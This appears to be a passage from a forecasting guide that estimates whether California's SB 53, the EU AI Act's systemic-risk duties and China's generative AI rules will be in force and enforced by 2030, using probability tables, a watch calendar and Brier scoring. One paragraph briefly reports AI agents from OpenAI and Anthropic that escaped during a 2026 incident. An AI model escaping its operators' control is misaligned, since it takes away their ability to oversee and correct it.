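The chance that both rules pass the working test would be 81% (0.95 × 0.85) if the two outcomes were independent, and it can't be higher than 85%, the lower of the two estimates. The same campaign could easily produce both kinds of action, so 83% is a reasonable middle figure. If the CAC's 2027 campaign doesn't target unfiled services, the filing estimate should fall to about 70% and the combined estimate to about 68%.

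### Signs that filing is becoming a formality

Filing could pass the working test and still mean very little. A single warning to an obscure website would count as enforcement, even if officials had stopped testing the leading models. These signs would be more informative:

- Companies start describing the service filing the way they already describe the algorithm filing, as paperwork that takes days or weeks and involves no direct testing.
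- The number of accepted services jumps without any sign that the CAC has more staff or better testing tools.
- App stores stop asking for a filing number, or well-known chatbots operate without one for months and nothing happens to them.
- Two annual campaigns in a row leave unfiled services off their list of targets.
- Developers replace the model behind a filed service without going through new tests.

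The last sign may already be visible, since only one of the more than 1,100 filed services changed its filing details in September and October 2026. AI companies often release new models several times a year, so many updates may not trigger a new filing. The notice doesn't show whether officials test those updates in some other way. If a chatbot that filed in 2023 still uses the same approval in 2029 and nobody has tested its newer models, its filing number will show only that an older model passed.

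A rise in local registrations is a weaker sign. At the pace of September and October 2026, registrations would overtake national filings around May 2027. But each registered application runs on a model that has already been through the national process, so the rise would matter only if companies used local registration, the easier route, for models that hadn't.

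## How to combine the estimates and revise them

A rule is in force and enforced on 1 January 2030 only if it gets past every legal threat and the responsible authority then uses it. To find the chance of that, take the chance that the rule survives the first threat, multiply by the chance that it survives the second if it survived the first, and so on. Then multiply by the chance of enforcement if the rule is still in force. With three threats:

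P(in force and enforced) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × P(E | S₁, S₂, S₃)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ stand for surviving each threat, E stands for enforcement in 2028 or 2029, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Multiplying the chances of surviving each threat in sequence avoids double counting. For SB 53, the assumed risks from Congress (21%), the courts (3%) and California's own lawmakers (15%) add up to 39%, but multiplying the survival chances (0.79 × 0.97 × 0.85) gives a total risk of 35%. The sum is higher because it counts some futures twice, such as one where California replaces the law in 2027 and Congress would have displaced it in 2028 anyway.

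The "given that" also matters because threats can be linked. The Justice Department's new task force coordinates civil lawsuits over advanced AI, and National Law Review reports that it will also advise on legislation that promotes the technology "without burdensome regulation". An administration determined to remove SB 53 could therefore fight it in court and in Congress at the same time. Enforcement and court challenges are linked too, since a company that California accuses of breaking the law can raise a free speech defence. If no court has blocked SB 53, it is therefore more likely that nobody tried to enforce it.

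All the low, middle and high values below are assumptions, based on the evidence about each regime.

### SB 53

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress doesn't displace the main duties | 69% | 79% | 85% |
| No court order blocks both main duties | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| California keeps SB 53 and doesn't replace it | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| In force (product of the first three) | 43% | 65% | 80% |
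| Enforced in 2028–29, if in force | 31% | 50% | 66% |
| **In force and enforced** | **13%** | **33%** | **53%** |

The low value for Congress doubles the assumed chance of an override in 2027–28, and the high value halves it. The low value for the courts assumes that judges treat compelled risk reports as opinion. California's low value reflects how far Governor Newsom's November recommendations go beyond transparency. They include ongoing oversight of developers and emergency responses by the state (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Lawmakers might find it easier to write a new statute covering these than to amend the old one.

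The middle value for enforcement is the earlier 52%, reduced slightly for the 3% chance that California agrees not to enforce the law.

The low and high results are more extreme than a realistic range, because they require all four inputs to be wrong in the same direction. Changing one input at a time is more informative:

- enforcement alone moves the result between 20% and 43%;
- California's lawmakers move it between 27% and 36%;
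- Congress moves it between 28% and 35%;
- the courts move it between 30% and 33%.

A forecaster with limited time for SB 53 should therefore read the attorney general's court filings before counting votes in Congress. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's first choices about how to apply the law, such as how detailed a safety framework must be, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Those choices should also change the enforcement estimate, because an attorney general can more easily enforce a detailed framework than a vague one.

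### The EU duties and China's rules

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: lawmakers don't remove, suspend or replace the duties | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| EU: no court annuls them | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| EU: enforced in 2028–29, if in force | 76% | 90% | 95% |
| **EU: in force and enforced** | **63%** | **84%** | **92%** |
| China: both duties survive in some text | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| China: they remain in the current texts, if they survive | 35% | 52% | 70% |
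| China: both enforced in 2028–29, if in force | 68% | 83% | 90% |
| **China: in force and enforced** | **21%** | **41%** | **62%** |

The EU's low value for lawmakers is based on an 80% chance of another amending law and a 50% chance that such a law changes the systemic-risk duties. The middle value is based on chances of 50% and 30%.

China's result is low because officials are likely to rewrite the rules, even though companies will probably still have to file and label. The generative AI measures have an assumed 57% chance of remaining in force, and the labelling measures 78%. The chance that both remain is 44% if the two are independent, and at most 57%, so 50% is a reasonable middle figure. Dividing that by the 96% chance that both duties survive in some form gives the 52% in the table.

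With the middle values, the four outcomes look like this. Rounding leaves China's first four figures one point short of 100%.

| | In force and enforced | In force, unenforced | Carried over | Gone or suspended | Main duties enforced under any text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 7% | 43% |
| EU duties | 84% | 9% | 4% | 3% | 87% |
| China's rules | 41% | 8% | 46% | 4% | 80% |

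The last column overlaps with the others. It also counts cases where a replacement is in force and an authority enforces it, which almost doubles the forecast for China. Questions about "the Interim Measures" and "China's filing duty" can therefore have very different correct answers.

For SB 53, the last column is based on a 30% chance of enforcement under a federal replacement. The chance is low because a law signed in 2028 or 2029 would leave little time for a first case.

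### Converting a forecast to a different deadline

Published forecasts rarely end on 1 January 2030. If an event is equally likely at every moment, a forecast for one period converts to another with this formula:

new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability)^(new period ÷ old period)

Manifold's question on whether federal law will preempt SB 53 by November 2028 stood at 50% on 19 April 2026. If the deadline is in the middle of that month, the question covers 2.58 years. The chance of no preemption in any one year is then 0.5^(1 ÷ 2.58), or about 76%, so the yearly risk is about 24%. From April 2026 to 1 January 2030 is 3.70 years, so the chance of preemption by then is 1 − 0.5^(3.70 ÷ 2.58), or about 63%.

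However, Congress is more likely to act at some times than others. It passes many of its biggest laws at the end of the year, attached to must-pass bills, and an election can suddenly change the odds. The next table keeps the same 50% and changes only the timing of the risk.

| When Congress could preempt SB 53 | By mid-November 2028 | By 1 January 2030 | By 1 January 2030, if nothing passes by 3 January 2027 |
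|---|---|---|---|
| At any time, with equal risk | 50% | 63% | 55% |
| Only in December, with equal risk each year | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| Only before the current Congress ends | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The second row is higher because two Decembers fall before the Manifold deadline and four fall before 2030. The third row describes a trader who thought in April that only a Republican Congress would pass preemption. None of the three patterns is quite right, but they show that assuming a constant rate can make an estimate wrong by dozens of percentage points once some of the period has passed.

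The earlier estimate of 21% avoids this problem by giving the old Congress, 2027–28 and 2029 separate risks.

The 63% estimate deserves little weight, even as a starting point, because it is based on a 50% figure from a market with almost no trading. Weighting the 63% estimate at 5% and the 21% estimate at 95% would give 23%, which is barely different from 21%.

The formula also can't convert the probability that something will happen by a date into the probability that it will be true on that date. The difference matters for temporary measures, such as the three-year freeze in the June draft, because they can take effect and expire before the date in question.

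### Causes that could affect several regimes

If three regimes each have an 80% chance of surviving and their fates are independent, the chance that all three survive is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If the same events decide all three fates, that chance can be as high as 80%, which helps anyone who needs every regime to last. But the chance that at least one survives can then fall from over 99% to as low as 80%, which hurts anyone who needs only one to last.

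The regimes' chances of survival are usually partly correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a political climate in which each regime has a 95% chance of surviving, and a 50% chance of one in which each has a 65% chance. Each regime's overall chance is still 80%, but the chance that all three survive is 57%, compared with 51% if their chances were independent.

A severe AI incident is the most obvious shared cause, because one has already happened. Within weeks of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, members of both parties in Congress cited it when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. California sued over the attack, and the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. ECO reports that Virkkunen, when asked what might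 happen next in Europe, pointed out that several US states were already investigating. House members have since formed an AI safety caucus of more than two dozen, which Lau and colleagues say will assess the causes of future incidents and inform Congress's response.

Another incident would raise the chance of enforcement, but it would also give lawmakers a reason to replace the rules with stricter ones. For SB 53, suppose an incident in 2027 had these effects:

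- the chance of a federal override rises from 21% to 35%, with nine in ten overrides imposing equivalent duties;
- the chance that California keeps SB 53 without replacing it falls from 85% to 75%;
- the chance of enforcement under Californian law rises from 50% to 65%.

The forecast for "in force and enforced" would fall from 33% to 31%, while the forecast for the main duties under any text would rise from 43% to 50%. Two people could therefore revise in opposite directions after the same news and both be right, because they are forecasting different things.

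A US trade deal would affect fewer regimes. If the EU promised lighter enforcement in return for lower tariffs, the 90% enforcement estimate might fall to 76%, which would lower the EU result from 84% to 71%. The deal would not directly affect SB 53. China has little reason to give up control over the output of Chinese chatbots, though it might make many other concessions in a trade deal with Washington.

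A slump in AI investment would mainly reduce enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic attract much of California's AI investment, and the AI Office has questioned them more closely than any other company. If they ran short of money, officials in Sacramento and Brussels would worry that enforcement could put them out of business, and the companies might release fewer models and cause fewer incidents. China could ease filing for struggling start-ups. A slump would also leave companies less to spend on lobbying for preemption, so its effect on SB 53's legal survival is unclear.

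If the three outcomes are independent, the figures in the last column of the outcomes table give a 30% chance that all three sets of duties are in force somewhere and enforced. If the outcomes are linked, the chance could be as high as 43%. China's enforcement depends mostly on its own concerns about content, which an American incident or a European trade dispute would hardly change, so a figure near the bottom of that range, such as 33%, seems reasonable.

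### What to watch, and when

| Date | Event | How to revise |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Congress finishes its yearly defence bill | SB 53 down sharply if preemption is in the final text |
| 3 January 2027 | The current Congress ends | SB 53 up by about a point if nothing has passed |
| 8 January 2027 | Comments close on EU guidelines for the "nudification" ban | No change, because the ban is separate from the systemic-risk duties |
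| Early 2027 | Utah lawmakers consider a new version of Fiefia's AI safety bill | SB 53 down very slightly if it passes, because companies would want a federal rule more |
| 2027 | California publishes its first totals of incident reports | SB 53 enforcement up if there are many; down if there are almost none after a year of public incidents |
| Mid-2027 | China's yearly internet campaigns | China down if unfiled AI services are missing from the targets |
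| Autumn 2027 | California's governor signs or vetoes the year's AI bills | SB 53 enforcement up if the bills add clear deadlines and audits; "in force" down if they replace the statute |
| 2 December 2027 | The EU's rules for high-risk AI start | EU down if another delay reopens the Act; up slightly if they start on time |
| 1 January 2028 | The two-year enforcement window opens, and the EU's new budget begins | EU enforcement up if the AI Office gets more staff; down if it loses them |
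| Autumn 2028 | China's new legislature probably publishes its five-year plan | If an AI law is a priority, more weight on "carried over" and less on "in force" |
| 2 August 2028 | The Commission's evaluation of the AI Office is due | EU up if it reports regular use of the new powers; down if it proposes lighter duties |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential and congressional elections | SB 53 down if Republicans win everything; more weight on a federal floor if Democrats do |
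| December 2028 | About the last month for China to start reviewing an AI law that could apply by 2030 | China's current texts up if the review hasn't started |
| January 2029 | A new Congress and president take office | SB 53 down if a bill with ceiling preemption starts moving |
| April 2029 | The European Parliament probably holds its last votes before the election | EU up if no law changing the duties has passed |
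| 2 August 2029 | The Commission's report on the whole AI Act is due | Almost no change for 2030; more important for later years |
| 31 December 2029 | The enforcement window closes | Any regime with no public, formal action in two years fails the working test |

The Utah entry is based on Keith, who reports that Fiefia withdrew his bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

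An event that fails to happen should also change a forecast. The EU duties have an assumed 15% chance of being changed by new legislation before 2030. The Commission would probably have to publish a proposal by September 2028 to get it through before the European election. Suppose that in 90% of the futures where the duties change, a proposal is public by then. If that month ends without one, the remaining chance of a change is:

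(0.15 × 0.10) ÷ (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85) = about 2%

The forecaster should then raise the first EU input from 94% to about 99%. Many people skip updates like this because no headline prompts them. Putting the deadlines in a calendar prevents most of these omissions.

### Scoring the forecasts

These are the Brier scores (squared gaps, so lower is better) that the middle estimates of "in force and enforced" would earn:

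| | Forecast | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| EU duties | 84% | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| China's rules | 41% | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The average of the three scores could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. If the probabilities are right, the expected average is 0.20, a little better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Three results are far too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The score becomes useful when the same person also forecasts smaller events along the way, such as whether the Commission will open formal proceedings in 2027 or whether a new Chinese draft will keep the filing duty.

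Forecasters can also score all four outcomes at once by adding up their squared gaps, which gives a total between 0 and 2. If SB 53 ended up "carried over", the forecast of 33%, 32%, 28% and 7% would score 0.73, while a forecast of 25% for each outcome would score 0.75. Unlike the yes-or-no score, this total gives forecasters credit for seeing that a replacement was likely.

Each revision needs a date so that forecasters can be compared fairly, using the forecasts they held on the same day. Someone who moves to 99% in December 2029 will get an excellent score just by following the news. Averaging the scores of the forecasts held on 1 January of each year from 2027 to 2029 gives more credit to forecasters who predicted the result early.

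Forecasters should also agree now on what will settle the question. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August 2026, while other accounts give 29 August. The five-day gap made no difference then, but it would if the only request in the window went out around 1 January 2028. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. Both kinds count under the working test used here, but if the question asked only about "formal action", forecasters could disagree in 2030 about whether a simple request qualified.
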